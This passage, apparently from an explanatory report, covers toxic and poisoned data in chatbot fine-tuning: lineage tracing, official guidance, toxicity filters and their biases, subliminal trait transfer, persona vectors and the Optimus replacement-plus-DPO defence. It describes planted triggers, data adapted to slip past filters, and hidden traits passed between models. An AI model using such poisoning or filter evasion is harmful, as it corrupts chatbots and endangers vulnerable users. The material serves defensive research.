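The developer ends up with Ines's question, Rook's insult and the supplier's name. Anyone who handled the reply could have seen that it was cruel, but the developer can't tell whether the moderators deleted it or whether Rook wrote many more like it. Corrections get lost too. If the volunteer removes the insult from GardenTalk after a complaint, the older copy stays in EverydayHelp because nobody knows to tell the supplier.

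The same insult can also reach the developer twice. Suppose the developer also uses GardenTalk and takes 3% of the training set from each source, intending to limit any one adversary to 3%. If Rook wrote everything in both portions, Rook supplied 6%. Deleting exact duplicates won't fix this, because the supplier's spelling corrections have made the copies slightly different.

### How often datasets lose their lineage

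Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, audited 44 widely used collections of fine-tuning data, containing 1,858 datasets in total. They found that more than 70% of the licences for popular datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face were unspecified. Of the Hugging Face licences they analysed, 66% were in a different category of permitted use from the one the original author had chosen, often a more permissive one.

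By searching papers and project pages, the team reduced the unspecified share from over 72% to 30%. Much of the missing information therefore still existed but hadn't been recorded with the data. The address of a forum thread is probably lost even more often than a licence, because a licence is a short label that people have legal reasons to copy correctly. The team also points out that copyright disputes discourage people from naming their sources.

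The audit is three years old, but more recent work suggests that repackaging is still normal. According to *OpenDataArena* (2025), most new open datasets for fine-tuning and related training reuse existing ones, and little of the data is made from scratch.

*Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used language-model agents to trace this reuse. For each dataset, the agents read its description page and any linked papers and blogs, listed the datasets it was built from, and then did the same for those. People checked the agents' uncertain answers. The search started from 83 popular datasets and produced a network of 430 datasets with 971 links.

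These studies traced another kind of unwanted content, test questions that end up in training data. Caco-1.3M, a dataset for teaching reasoning, contained 38% of the problems in a mathematics test called Omni-Math. Its makers hadn't added the test directly, but they had used two datasets that contained 79% and 58% of it. Insults could spread in the same way, though these studies didn't measure toxicity.

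The team also found material that had entered a dataset by more than one path. In open-instruct-v1, an extreme case, 46% of the examples were redundant because the dataset had absorbed overlapping sources. Such duplication matters if the success of poisoning depends on the number of toxic examples, since 20 planted pairs that arrive by three paths become 60. Repeated copies may teach a model less than 60 different pairs would, but it isn't safe for a developer to assume so.

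General-purpose datasets, the group closest to everyday conversation, had the shortest recorded histories. Tracing stopped immediately at 68% of them because they were released before 2020 or had no identifiable source. Some of these may be original, while others may be poorly documented. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find a source that a dataset's creator omits or conceals.

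They argue that lineage is more reliable than comparing texts, because a link between two datasets remains valid after someone rewrites the examples. Lineage can connect EverydayHelp to GardenTalk if EverydayHelp's description names it. It doesn't help with the supplier's data, because the supplier has a commercial reason to hide that the data was free. The developer then has to search public datasets for similar text, which may still work because the supplier changed only the spelling.

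### Which route to name

Rook's insult spans several of the five routes that Cheruvu and colleagues list. It began on a forum, was stored in a public repository and came from a supplier. If Rook only wanted to hurt Ines, the insult also belongs to the route without an adversary.

The scheme has this trouble because it combines two facts, the channel the data came through and the intent behind it. Four of the routes describe how an adversary gets data to the developer, while the fifth covers cases with no adversary and could involve any of the same channels. Records will be clearer if the developer lists the channels in order and records intent separately, usually as "unknown".

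Whether a post "aimed at nobody in particular" counts as poisoning depends on what its author intended. Rook had no model in mind, so the insult is incidental contamination. A member of r/poisonai who posts nonsense for any AI company to collect is attempting poisoning, even without targeting a particular company. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, uses a similar criterion. Its entry on training data poisoning describes an adversary who manipulates data to influence the resulting model's behaviour, and doesn't require the adversary to know whose model it will be.

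Intent can also change on the way. The resale would be poisoning if the supplier picked out Rook's insult to damage the developer's chatbot.

A supplier who only wants to be paid is a harder case. Suppose the developer rejects a delivery because a filter flagged 400 pairs, and the supplier rewords those pairs until they pass. The supplier isn't trying to harm the chatbot, so this isn't poisoning in the strict sense, but the remaining toxic pairs are now adapted to the developer's filter. When choosing defences, it is therefore more useful to ask whether anyone had a reason and an opportunity to get past the checks than whether anyone meant to harm the chatbot.

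A developer who can see only the last step should record only that step, for example as "bought from this supplier, earlier origin unknown". Calling the case "supplier poisoning" would accuse the supplier without proof. The label "ordinary forum abuse" would be just as unfounded, and more dangerous because it would justify trusting a filter's usual error rate.

### The argument that the route doesn't matter

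Someone could object that all this record-keeping is beside the point, because the model never sees where a conversation came from. The argument goes like this:

1. Training uses only the text of a pair, so two identical pairs have the same effect at the same point in training, whoever wrote them.
2. A defence can examine or change that text without knowing its origin.
3. A developer should therefore build a defence that works on any text, and can ignore the route.

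Both premises are true. Cheruvu and colleagues come close to the conclusion in practice, since their defence treats all fine-tuning data as untrusted and handles it the same way on every route. Much earlier research ignored the route. Carlini and colleagues complain that a very large literature presumes an adversary can alter the training data, and then studies what happens next. The argument also has practical support, because records of origin are often missing or wrong, and false records can't undermine a defence that doesn't need them.

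The conclusion still doesn't follow, because how well a defence works on a text can depend on who wrote it and why. Suppose a filter removes 900 toxic pairs from a dataset. If the pairs came from people like Rook, and the filter catches 90% of ordinary abuse, 100 toxic pairs remain. If an adversary wrote them to get past filters, and the filter catches only 30%, 2,100 remain. The developer sees 900 removed pairs either way, and the pairs may look much alike. Knowing the route helps the developer decide which estimate to believe. Even Cheruvu and colleagues test their defence separately against adversaries who know about it, which would be unnecessary if it made no difference who wrote the text.

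The route also affects whether the developer should expect more toxic data. A hundred toxic pairs in a fixed file only need to be removed once, but if they came from last week's users, the developer should expect more this week, even after cleaning the current data.

It also affects whether removing a source will help. If one malicious worker wrote all the toxic pairs, the developer can drop that worker's conversations and retrain. In the gardening case, dropping the supplier removes one copy of Rook's insult but leaves the one from GardenTalk. Without lineage records, the developer may conclude that the supplier was never the problem.

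Always assuming the worst route is reasonable for a company with the staff to do it. A hobbyist who treated every pair as the work of a skilled adversary would have to read everything or use almost nothing, so even a rough idea of the route helps them decide what to check in the time they have.

### What each record certifies

Matching hashes show that two copies of a file are identical. A digital signature also links the file to a person or organisation. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a signature from the file, and gives out a matching public key that anyone can use to check it. An intruder who replaces both the file and its hash still can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. A certificate authority can confirm who owns the key.

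Like a matching hash, a valid signature doesn't show that the content is harmless. If the volunteer signs GardenTalk, the signature also stops being useful after the next step, because EverydayHelp is a different file and the signature doesn't match anything in it.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key approved exactly this file | Whether the file is clean, and where its contents came from |
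| Dataset documentation | What the creator says about sources, collection and processing | Whether the creator is honest and well informed |
| Signed log of changes | What happened to the data after the log began | Everything that happened before |
| Content credentials | Which statements about origin and editing someone attached to a file | Whether the content or the statements are true |
| Supplier's certification | The supplier has declared that it knows of no compromised data | What the supplier failed to notice or chose to hide |
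| Proof of training | The developer trained on the data it declared | Whether that data was toxic |

Dataset documentation records the widest range of information. One well-known format, the datasheet, covers why someone made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and who maintains it. Writing datasheets for a mixture of hundreds of datasets is tedious, so Mahari and colleagues built a tool that generates a summary, called a Data Provenance Card, from their audit. The card can show that a dataset's text came from Reddit, but it doesn't identify the thread, so a developer can't use it to find out whether moderators removed a particular post.

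Content credentials, designed mainly for media such as photographs, attach cryptographically protected information about a file's creator and edits. Even if a forum attached them to its pages, scraping would probably remove them, because a scraper that copies the text into a new file leaves them behind.

Proofs of training address a different gap, between the data a developer declares and the data it uses. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone demonstrate a fact without revealing the private information behind it. In that scheme, provenance records establish which datasets were eligible, and the proofs show which batches of examples the developer used. A customer could then check that a chatbot's developer hadn't added EverydayHelp without declaring it, but the check wouldn't show whether the approved datasets contained insults.

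The most useful record for a small developer is also among the easiest to keep. It is a set of extra columns that store each pair's source, version, original row number and date of arrival. If the volunteer had kept the thread's address and everyone after had preserved it, the developer could have checked whether Rook's post was still online. The columns should distinguish what the developer verified from what a supplier claimed. Storing addresses does put privacy at risk, since an address can lead back to the person who wrote the post.

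### Official guidance and whom it reaches

The most detailed official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends a signed log where people can add entries but not change old ones. The creator signs the original data, and anyone who changes the data signs the new version. If the log's certificate fails a check just before training, the developer should stop and audit the data.

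The NSA also suggests requiring dataset and model providers to certify that their products are free from *known* compromised data. The supplier in the gardening case could truthfully certify this without having read Rook's reply.

Some of the advice fits chatbots badly. When there are few poisoned examples, the guidance proposes adding clean data until it outnumbers them, but Souly and colleagues' experiments suggest that this does little against a trigger. The guidance also says that abrupt changes in a model's performance point to an attack, while slow ones more likely come from data drift, a gradual change in what users send. But adding a badly contaminated forum scrape will cause an abrupt change with no attacker involved, and a patient group of hostile users can cause a slow one.

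The sheet is voluntary and written mainly for defence contractors, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. A hobbyist can still follow the parts about hashes, signatures and logs, but has little power to demand a certificate from a supplier. The recommendation that applies directly to small developers is that organisations without the resources to vet web-crawled data shouldn't use it until some trust infrastructure exists. Following it requires knowing which data is web-crawled, and a buyer can't tell this once the gardening posts are on sale as customer conversations.

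ATLAS is free to use and imposes no duties. The July 2026 version covers several of the routes. Its entry on training data poisoning (AML.T0020) explicitly includes fine-tuning, false labels and manipulated feedback. AML.T0010.002 covers poisoned public datasets and labelling services, and AML.T0008.002 covers expired domains. MITRE's older entry *Publish Poisoned Datasets* was numbered AML.T0019, but the current version lists published datasets under AML.T0115.000, so citations should give the version as well as the number.

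MITRE rates training data poisoning as "Realized" in ATLAS, the label it uses for techniques seen in real incidents. The entry covers every kind of AI system, so the rating is consistent with the lack of confirmed cases involving toxic conversation datasets. ATLAS is a good checklist of what an adversary could do, but it is much less useful for understanding Rook, who wasn't attacking a model.

The same is true of NIST's taxonomy, which is also voluntary. It distinguishes attackers who control training examples from those who also control the labels, which helps in comparing a forum user with a dataset's publisher. But it classifies attacks, so an insult that reached a dataset by accident doesn't fit easily into it.

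The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The summary must list the main sources, such as large public datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, but need not list individual documents. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing it in August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older models.

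Most small developers who fine-tune a model don't have to publish such a summary. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally counts as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. These developers can read the summary for their base model and may learn that it was trained on a forum with a bad reputation, but that summary doesn't cover the conversations they bought themselves.

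## What reading and filtering the data can establish

Records of origin rarely show whether a conversation is harmful, so a developer also has to examine the text. One person can read a few thousand pairs. For larger datasets, developers usually score each pair with a toxicity classifier and remove every pair whose score reaches a chosen threshold.

### Choosing a threshold

A high threshold removes only the pairs with the highest toxicity scores, so it misses many toxic pairs. A low threshold catches more of them but also removes more harmless pairs. In this invented example, 500 of 10,000 pairs are toxic, and the developer tries three thresholds on scores from 0 to 1.

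| Threshold | Toxic pairs removed | Toxic pairs left | Harmless pairs removed | Toxic share of the remaining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 150 | 350 | 10 | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 350 | 150 | 190 | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 450 | 50 | 1,425 | 0.6% |

At 0.5, the filter's recall is 70%, because it catches 350 of the 500 toxic pairs. Its precision, the share of removed pairs that really are toxic, is 350 out of 540, or 65%. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score:

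$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The F1 score is 67% at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 45% at 0.9 and 38% at 0.2. But F1 weights precision and recall equally, and a developer may care more about one than the other. A developer with plenty of spare conversations might well lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2, which would remove another 100 toxic pairs along with another 1,235 harmless ones.

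Precision also depends on how much of the data is toxic. If only 50 of the 10,000 pairs were toxic, the same filter at 0.5 would remove 35 toxic pairs and 199 harmless ones, and its precision would fall to 15%. A filter therefore looks more precise in a test where half the examples are toxic than it will be on an ordinary forum.

In a real dataset, the developer doesn't know any of these numbers. The developer can estimate precision by reading a random sample of the removed pairs, but needs to read a sample of the kept pairs to see what the filter missed. That takes more reading, since 300 of the pairs kept at 0.5 would include only about five toxic ones.

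A classifier's recommended threshold can miss most toxic material. Weeks and colleagues found that Perspective, the Google classifier used in many of the forum studies, caught only 17.3% of their toxic material at the recommended threshold of 0.9, so they lowered it to 0.5. A score of 0.9 also doesn't mean a 90% chance that a comment is toxic. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report that Google's developers scaled the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, which no real forum resembles.

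### Three filters on the same conversations

Cheruvu and colleagues compared Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service with their own filter, which relies on a safety-trained model's tendency to refuse. They showed LLaMA-2-Chat a context-response pair and asked whether it would be safe to write the next turn. The filter labelled the pair toxic if the model gave "no" a probability of at least 50%. They averaged the answers over ten wordings of the question. The method needs no labelled examples.

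Across two collections, one of offensive replies and one of subtler problems (agreement with toxic remarks, stereotypes and ignored distress), Perspective's F1 scores averaged 70%, OpenAI's 74.5%, and the refusal method's 90.3%. The refusal method's figure uses whichever size of LLaMA-2-Chat did best on each collection. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, averaged only 78%. Vicuna models, which have less safety training, did worse than LLaMA-2-Chat, so the refusal training probably matters.

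Part of the gap may come from the threshold. At 0.5, Perspective wrongly flagged fewer than 0.4% of the harmless pairs, so there was room to lower the threshold and catch more harmful ones. The OpenAI result also comes from an older version of that service.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of toxicity.

| Kind of toxic reply | Caught by Perspective | Caught by OpenAI's service |
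|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a toxic remark | 84.0% | 69.5% |
| Voicing a stereotype | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| Ignoring a user's distress | 19.7% | 36.5% |

A companion chatbot developer who relied on Perspective would miss four in five of the replies most likely to hurt a user in crisis. Using both services would help catch stereotypes, but neither is much use for catching harmful replies to users in distress.

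The false-alarm rates would probably be higher on forum data. All the harmless pairs in this test came from PersonaChat, whose friendly small talk is easy to tell apart from abuse. A harder test would include decent replies to abusive remarks. A filter that scores the context together with the reply may flag such a pair because of what the first person wrote.

Removing decent replies to abuse could do real damage, because those replies teach a chatbot not to join in. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 replies to abusive remarks, of which 400 are toxic. A filter that removes 80% of the toxic replies and 90% of the decent ones leaves 80 toxic and 60 decent. The toxic share of replies to abuse rises from 40% to 57%, even though the dataset as a whole is cleaner. Scoring each reply without the remark it answers avoids this, but misses replies that are toxic only in context. A developer can score each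 reply both alone and together with the remark, then read the exchanges where the two scores disagree.

### Why the leftovers matter

Cheruvu and colleagues then fine-tuned chatbots on the data each filter left behind. The table shows the results for LLaMA-2-Chat, with estimates of the remaining toxic pairs based on each filter's measured recall. The response toxicity rates are for toxic contexts.

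| Filter | Offensive pairs left | Response toxicity rate | Subtler toxic pairs left | Response toxicity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12,000 | 50.8% | 2,200 | 59.6% |
| OpenAI | about 5,400 | 38.0% | about 780 | 53.0% |
| Perspective | about 5,700 | 29.0% | about 970 | 51.7% |
| Refusal method | about 1,700 | 28.2% | about 370 | 44.1% |
| No toxic pairs in the data | 0 | 8.8% | 0 | 13.1% |

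Filtering lowered the chatbot's rate of toxic replies in every case, but never to the rate it had with clean data. The same was true of the two smaller base models. The refusal method removed over 80% of the subtler pairs, leaving about 370, less than 2% of the filtered dataset. Trained on that dataset, the chatbot still replied toxically to 44% of toxic contexts.

This matches the earlier experiments, where the first small amount of toxic data caused a disproportionate share of the harm, probably because the friendly pairs contain so few replies to abuse.

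Recall alone doesn't predict how toxic the chatbot will be. On offensive replies, the refusal filter left less than a third as many toxic pairs as Perspective, yet the chatbots trained on the two filtered datasets were about equally toxic. OpenAI's service left slightly fewer toxic pairs than Perspective but led to a clearly more toxic chatbot. Cheruvu and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps Perspective removes the most blatant insults, which are easy for a chatbot to learn and for the team's final classifier to detect. A developer choosing between filters should fine-tune a small test model on the output of each, because the filter with the best F1 score may not produce the least toxic chatbot.

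### When the filter matches the abuse

Weeks and colleagues got much better results from filtering. With 30% of conversations poisoned by the toxic Reddit chatbot, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 60.5% of toxic contexts. Filtering with the team's own classifier reduced that rate to 5.9%, and reduced toxic replies to clean contexts from 22% to zero.

The filter caught 96.7% of the toxic replies, but it had an unusual advantage because the same classifier had helped produce them. The toxic Reddit chatbot had learned from comments that the classifier scored above 99%, and the team had used the classifier again to pick the chatbot's most toxic replies. The same classifier also judged the finished chatbot, so any abuse it couldn't recognise would have passed the filter and then gone uncounted.

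Perspective is a fairer test because it had no part in selecting the toxic turns. It reduced the rate to 10.9%, which is still far better than its results in the *Optimus* experiments, probably because Weeks and colleagues' toxic turns were mostly open abuse.

To test a mismatch, the team retrained its classifier on only one category of abuse, insults. Recall fell to 70% on the data for DD-BART and to 60% on the data for BlenderBot. Cheruvu and colleagues got a similar result with another team's filter. It had transferred well between datasets in its original paper but reached F1 scores of only 49% and 60% on their datasets. A developer who doesn't know what kind of toxicity is in the data should expect results closer to these than to 96.7%.

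Filtering worked even better against triggers. The trigger that had worked in about 90% of contexts on DD-BART worked in 0.02% after filtering with the team's own filter and 0.7% after filtering with Perspective. If the filter caught 96.7% here too, about 240 of the 7,200 toxic pairs were left. The team's 1% experiment used about the same number, and triggers mostly failed there too. That number isn't safe in general, because Souly and colleagues planted triggers with fewer examples. The filter would also miss triggered replies that aren't openly abusive.

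All of these figures are for abuse that nobody had adapted to the filter, and adversaries who do adapt can weaken filters considerably.

### Harmless speech that filters remove

Filters wrongly flag some kinds of writing as toxic more often than others. Hartmann and colleagues' review found that Perspective disproportionately flags African-American English, writing by and about LGBTQIA+ people, and slurs that a group has reclaimed. It also tends to flag arguments against hatred. In one of Google's early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

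A modest difference in error rates can have a large effect. Suppose one in ten harmless pairs is in African-American English, and a filter wrongly removes 10% of those but only 2% of the rest. Pairs in African-American English then make up 36% of the harmless pairs removed. The chatbot loses examples of ordinary, kind conversation with speakers of the dialect, and may serve them worse as a result. Hartmann and colleagues make the same argument about the text used to train base models.

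The review also reports that Perspective misses much of the hatred aimed at marginalised groups, especially when it is implicit. Changing the threshold won't fix both problems, because a lower threshold catches more of this hatred but removes more harmless speech by members of those groups, and a higher one does the reverse.

The review's evidence of dialect bias, for African-American English, comes from studies published in 2019 and 2021. The bias was real, but Google has retrained Perspective since then, so its present size is uncertain. There is little reason to expect newer tools to be free of it, since the makers of Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, warn that their classifier may be biased against vulnerable minorities.

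Toxicity scores can also depend on language. One study in the review found that Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A developer using a threshold of 0.5 would keep the Hindi version and remove the English one.

The practical check is to read a sample of removed pairs from each community or dialect in the data and compare the error rates. The readers should include people who know the dialect, because annotators' backgrounds and beliefs affect what they label toxic in borderline cases. Outsiders might make the same mistakes as the classifier and so miss them.

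### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, will shut the tool down after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The company stopped taking new requests for access in February and isn't offering help with moving to another service.

The closure also makes old results harder to check. Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, around 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. A developer who filtered a dataset two years ago may therefore be unable to reproduce the result now, and won't be able to try next year. Anyone still using Perspective should save the scores with the date and threshold. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets,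 which will at least let people compare a new classifier with Perspective.

Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation omits. A developer who submitted each pair as one input, with the context first, may therefore have filtered long pairs without the tool scoring the reply.

No single tool has replaced it. Hartmann and colleagues assess the main candidates:

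| Tool | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Anyone can download it and keep a fixed copy | It learned from Jigsaw's data, flags profanity whatever the intent, and covers 7 languages to Perspective's 18 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Free to use | Its categories are fixed, and OpenAI can change the model without changing its name |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | The developer can write the definition of harm | Results depend on that wording, which people seldom record carefully |

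Some users are turning to general language models instead. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, people who ask what to use next are advised to combine a language model with automated rules. One of the people asking had found an older Gemini model inadequate for their community.

For a developer who filters training data, a downloadable model is the safest choice, because the same copy will give the same scores next year. Hartmann and colleagues also recommend this. It is also valuable for the developer to be able to define harm, for example by asking the model to flag replies that ignore distress, though the model may not detect them. Cheruvu and colleagues blame the failure of a rival defence partly on a Llama 3 guard model that scored their subtler examples poorly.

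### Traits that no reader can see

Reading and filtering both work only if harmful data looks harmful. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which harmful data can look harmless. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. The researchers told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers, and the student came to prefer owls too.

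*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the experiment in which the filter kept only answers made up entirely of three-digit numbers and separators. Reading these answers would not reveal the teacher's preference, but students trained on 10,000 of them still picked it up in some settings. One student trained on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves named wolves in 50% of its answers, up from 9%.

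Blank and colleagues explain this through the model's internal activity. Telling the teacher to love owls shifts that activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. A student built from the same model can imitate those numbers most easily by learning the same shift, which makes it love owls too. In a different model, the same direction means something else. The team took such directions from Qwen and OLMo models and found that each model's directions helped little or not at all in predicting the other's numbers.

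The effect has several other conditions:

- Both 2026 studies found it only with LoRA, and not when they trained the whole model. Adding too few or too many trainable numbers also weakened it.
- Only some traits pass. In Blank and colleagues' tests on Qwen, preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not.
- The student usually needs the same standing instructions in use as in training. When Nief and colleagues removed these instructions, the wolf student's 50% fell to 13%.

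Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which maps how 30 traits affect one another in four open models, also cites work that found the effect brittle. But the conditions are less reassuring for small developers, because hobbyists often use LoRA and have good reason to train a chatbot with the same instructions it will have after release. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method isn't public.

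Data other than numbers can also carry a trait. Blank and colleagues found the same mechanism in computer code and paraphrased text. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in all eight new kinds of task it tested, though its strength varied. In summaries, a preference for whales passed to the student model almost completely, while one for giraffes didn't pass at all. The paper also presents a method that reportedly identifies and blocks such traits without making the model worse at its task. The result is recent, so it's too early for developers to rely on the method for conversation data.

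Most of these experiments transferred a preference for an animal from one model to another, so they don't show how easily a habit of insulting people would transfer. But they show that finding nothing toxic in model-written data doesn't rule it out. Forum posts written by people don't carry this risk, but datasets like Alpaca, published chat logs and "human" conversations that a supplier's workers pasted from a chatbot might. The effect is best documented when a base model is fine-tuned on text from the same model. A developer can avoid doing this, but needs to know who or what wrote the data.

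### Predicting what the data will do

If the effect of a dataset depends on the model, the developer can use the model itself to examine the data. Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, make this possible. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated process can find one from a description of the trait in ordinary words. It collects the model's activity when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, and takes the difference between the two averages:

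$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

To flag training data, the developer can measure how far each response pushes the model in that direction, compared with the response $r_0$ that the model would have given itself:

$$s(c, r) = \frac{\big(h(c, r) - h(c, r_0)\big) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $h(c, r)$ is the model's average activity while it processes response $r$ in context $c$. Subtracting the activity for the model's own response matters because an abusive context may activate the trait regardless of the reply. A high score predicts that training on the pair will strengthen the trait.

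Suppose a user writes that they can't see the point of going on, and the reply in the dataset is "Sounds like a plan!" An ordinary filter would find no toxic words in the reply, but a vector for callousness could give it a high score because the model itself would have answered with concern.

Experiments by Blank and colleagues give some reason to expect such predictions to work. For 16 animals, they measured how well adding the corresponding direction to Qwen's activity made it favour that animal. The results predicted fairly well which preferences a student would learn from numbers, with a correlation of 0.75. Adding the right direction also helped the same model predict the teacher's numbers, a signal that no reader could have found in the text.

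The method still requires the developer to name a trait before looking for it, so a vector for insults may not detect bad medical advice. The score is also only a prediction. Wang and colleagues' "toxic persona" feature sometimes became more active in models that didn't go on to misbehave. As with any other filter, a developer who discarded every high-scoring pair could lose harmless data. Someone who fine-tunes through a company's service usually can't compute the score, because the service doesn't give customers access to the model's internal activity.

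## Training methods for data that may still be toxic

Some toxic pairs got past the filter in every experiment by Cheruvu and colleagues. A developer who expects the same can also change the training so that the remaining toxic pairs do less harm.

In the invented example of 1,000 replies to abusive remarks, filtering raised the toxic share from 40% to 57% because it also deleted most of the decent replies. If the developer instead replaces each flagged reply with a decent one, only the 80 toxic replies that the filter missed remain, and the toxic share falls to 8%. Replacement uses the same filter but gives the chatbot many examples of how to answer abuse well.

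### Replacing the toxic replies

Cheruvu and colleagues built their defence, Optimus, on this kind of replacement. It has four steps:

1. A toxicity classifier flags suspect pairs.
2. The developer keeps the context of each flagged pair and replaces the reply with a safe one. The team calls the new pairs "healing data".
3. The developer fine-tunes the base model on the corrected dataset.
4. The developer trains the resulting chatbot to prefer each safe reply to the toxic one it replaced, using direct preference optimization (DPO).

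The team tried two kinds of safe reply. One was a fixed sentence that apologises for not knowing what to say and thanks the user for sharing. For the other, the team instructed a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat to write an empathetic and considerate reply to each context.

The first three steps were enough for BlenderBot and BART, which gave fewer toxic replies than they did after training on clean data, whichever classifier the team used. LLaMA-2-Chat also needed the fourth step. The table gives its response toxicity rate on toxic contexts. The ranges cover three classifiers and, where the team replaced replies, both kinds of safe reply.

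| Training | Offensive replies | Agreement, stereotypes and ignored distress |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50.8% | 59.6% |
| Filtering only | 28.2–38.0% | 44.1–53.0% |
| Replacing flagged replies | 0.9–27.5% | 6.5–19.5% |
| Replacing flagged replies, then DPO | 0.2–15.4% | 3.0–9.7% |
| Clean data, no defence | 8.8% | 13.1% |

With all four steps, only one of the twelve combinations, OpenAI's moderation service with individually written replies, stayed above the clean rate, at 15.4%.

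Some of this improvement seems to come from Optimus reducing toxicity that the chatbot didn't get from the conversations. When the team applied Optimus to clean data, the rates also fell, from 8.8% to 6.7% and from 13.1% to 6.4%.

### How preference optimization works

For one context $c$ with a safe and a toxic reply, DPO tries to maximise

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(r_{\text{safe}} \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_{\text{safe}} \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(r_{\text{toxic}} \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_{\text{toxic}} \mid c)}\right)$$

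Here $\pi(r \mid c)$ is the probability that the chatbot gives reply $r$ in context $c$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for a frozen copy made before this step. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely a reply has become. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, as in the formula for reward models, and $\beta$ is a positive number the developer chooses. Training maximises the average of this quantity over all flagged contexts.

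Suppose Ana is nervous about her pottery class. The toxic reply tells her to stay home, and the safe one tells her that everyone is clumsy at first. At the start of training, the chatbot and its frozen copy are identical, so both fractions are 1 and their logarithms are 0. Since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, the whole expression is $\log 0.5$, or about −0.69.

Suppose training makes the safe reply four times as likely and the insult a quarter as likely. The logarithms are then about 1.39 and −1.39. With $\beta = 0.3$, the value in the team's main experiments, the number in the brackets is $0.3 \times 1.39 + 0.3 \times 1.39 \approx 0.83$, so $\sigma(0.83) \approx 0.70$ and the expression rises to about −0.36.

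With $\beta = 0.1$, the same change gives only $\sigma(0.28) \approx 0.57$, so there is more to gain by moving further from the frozen copy. In one comparison, lowering $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.1 cut toxic replies from 10.9% to 7.5% but made the chatbot slightly worse at predicting ordinary replies. But the paper's main results give 7.7%, not 10.9%, for what appears to be the same $\beta = 0.3$ setting, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

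The expression can also rise when both replies become less likely, as long as the insult's probability falls further. This may be one reason to fine-tune on the safe replies first. When the team left the safe replies out of the fine-tuning data and then applied DPO, the chatbot still gave toxic replies to 30.9% of contexts in the subtler category, compared with 3.2% for the full method.

False alarms are more dangerous here than in filtering. If the classifier flags a harmless reply as toxic, DPO trains the chatbot to avoid it, much as it would if a supplier had reversed the label. A classifier that wrongly flags African-American English could therefore teach the chatbot to avoid the dialect. The team's tests would probably not reveal this, because all their harmless pairs came from PersonaChat, which consists of friendly small talk.

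### What Optimus costs

The team measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real replies better. On the offensive data, perplexity was 4.27 after clean training, 5.31 after toxic training without a defence, and 5.8 to 6.2 with Optimus. In the subtler category, it rose from 5.46 with clean data to between 6.0 and 6.3. A separate score for how well replies fit their context hardly changed.

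These measurements used only harmless contexts, so they don't show whether the chatbot responds well to abuse or distress. The fixed sentence led to slightly fewer toxic replies than the individually written ones in five of six comparisons, but telling a person in crisis that the chatbot isn't sure what to say is a poor answer.

Ordinary fine-tuning on 22,000 pairs took 1.2 hours with two A100 graphics processors. Optimus took about 4.1 hours, including 1.25 hours to write roughly 2,200 safe replies. A small developer could manage that, although a larger or more toxic dataset would take longer.

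### How much the classifier can miss

Cheruvu and colleagues state in their abstract that Optimus works even when the classifier has "up to 85% degradation in Recall". In the experiment behind this claim, they reduced recall to 15% for one kind of toxic reply at a time, so the classifier missed 85% of that kind but worked normally on the other two. The table gives the chatbot's toxicity rate over all toxic contexts in the subtler category.

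| Kind of reply the classifier often missed | Recall of 15% | Recall of 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Voicing a stereotype | 13.6% | 10.4% |
| Ignoring a user's distress | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Agreeing with a toxic remark | 46.0% | 28.3% |

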